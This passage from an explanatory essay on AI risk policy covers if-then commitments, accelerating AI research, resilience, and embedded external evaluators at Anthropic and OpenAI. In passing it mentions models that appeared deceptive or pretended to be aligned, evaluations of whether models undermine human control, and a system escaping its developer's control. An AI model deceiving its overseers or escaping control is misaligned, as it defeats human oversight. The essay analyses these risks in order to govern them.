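where L is the time they take to build. With a ten-month buffer, tests every three months and protections that take a year, the developer may be five months short. It can then pause for five months or continue unprotected. An if-then commitment therefore doesn't remove the need to prepare early, unless the developer really will pause.

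Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare. If development doubles in speed, a capability gap that once took ten months to cross takes five. In a letter to Parliament, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that METR had found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

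Testers can also miss the trigger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so if a commitment took effect at exactly two, a company with a reason to continue could easily justify continuing. This is a practical problem, since in METR's view the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

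People may also redefine a trigger after a model meets it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause AI development if models appeared deceptive or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done such things, and developers have kept building stronger ones. But nobody made that commitment, and a careful author in 2020 might have required more than deception in a test. The example supports writing precise triggers early more than it supports pausing over a trigger invented afterward.

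Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to keep risks low for long. He thought regulation, and probably international coordination, would be necessary, because companies might include escape clauses that apply if a less careful rival is about to overtake them. He also thought the method suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. In a second essay, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), he recommended that companies develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing early versions and improving them. This reduces L, because a company can find faults in its procedures before the procedures are needed.

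### Where the opponents agree

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for treating AI as an ordinary, if very important, technology. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its effects to arrive gradually. Because they also thought forecasts of AI risk were too uncertain to guide policy, they recommended resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever the cause. They argued that restricting AI to a few companies would reduce resilience by making everyone depend on those companies' defenses.

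In the same month, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and soon build superintelligence. That November, authors from both sides wrote a joint essay for *Asterisk* magazine. They still disagreed about how soon AI would transform the world, but agreed that alignment was unsolved and that people should not let AI control critical systems. They supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and wanted governments to build the capacity to follow what AI companies were doing. They also agreed that it would be dangerous for a company to secretly use AI to make its AI rapidly more capable, and that governments should watch for this.

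This is good evidence that the case for some preparation does not depend on expecting dangerous capabilities soon. Like the table above, the shared list emphasizes finding out what is happening, and it contains little that would slow development.

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, who are among the skeptics, announced a new research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They want a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one part, and regard resilience as the most neglected. They also plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. The tests could prove their skepticism wrong, and are meant to give early warning if AI begins to automate its own development.

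"Resilience" can describe almost any measure. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. Governments should judge each measure by its own costs and benefits, because the usefulness of a disease-monitoring program doesn't show that every other "resilience" project is useful.

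### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, a form of the auditing that both sides had endorsed. Evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

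Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help rivals or criminals, but evaluators could examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require some redactions.

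On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December, White refused on commercial grounds but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

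OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions and does not let Transluce publish results about models used only inside the company. Transluce takes no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

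The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, since a company's strongest and least tested models are often internal. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors also lacked access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the voluntary program but said it did not fulfill Altman's pledge.

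Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to stay.

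These arrangements cost the public almost nothing and can uncover ordinary faults, so they are easy for skeptics to accept. They also took only weeks or months to set up, far less time than passing a law takes. But warning time starts when evidence persuades decision-makers, and a legislator who cannot see the evidence has to rely on the evaluator's word. Legal authority to obtain the unredacted findings in confidence would solve much of this problem without making trade secrets public.

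### Too weak for the worst case

People who fear a catastrophe soon can object that this approach chooses measures for the wrong reason. Measures pass the no-regret test because they are useful even without dangerous AI, which is weak evidence that they would work well against it. Incident reports help people learn from accidents, but they would come too late if the first serious accident were irreversible. Better disease monitoring would not stop a system that had escaped its developer's control.

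Suppose an agreed package of preparations removes a tenth of the risk. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would now put it at 0.09% and may think that is enough. Someone who started at 10% would still see a 9% chance and want much stronger measures. Both should support the package, but politicians could treat their agreement as proof that nothing more is necessary.

If-then commitments have a similar weakness. The essay *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty under which countries would halt AI development once models reached dangerous capabilities. A critical commenter asks whether this means racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments probably cannot be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. Irving and Miotti want developers to stop now for that reason.

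Kapoor and colleagues would reply that the worst case assumes a superintelligence able to overcome every institution, which they doubt. They may be right, but resilience is a poor answer for anyone who isn't convinced. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Kapoor and colleagues' view is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment.

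A better defense of the agreed measures is that they make stronger ones quicker to adopt. A government that already has trained evaluators and access to company records can enforce a halt much sooner than one that has to start by hiring. But this helps only if the stronger measures remain possible, and some kinds of resilience could make them harder to carry out. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor hoped people with very different views of AI could agree on research funding, early warning systems and whistleblower protection. They also cautiously favored releasing open models so that more defenders could use them, but acknowledged that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who fears that outcome would not see an irreversible release as a no-regret measure.
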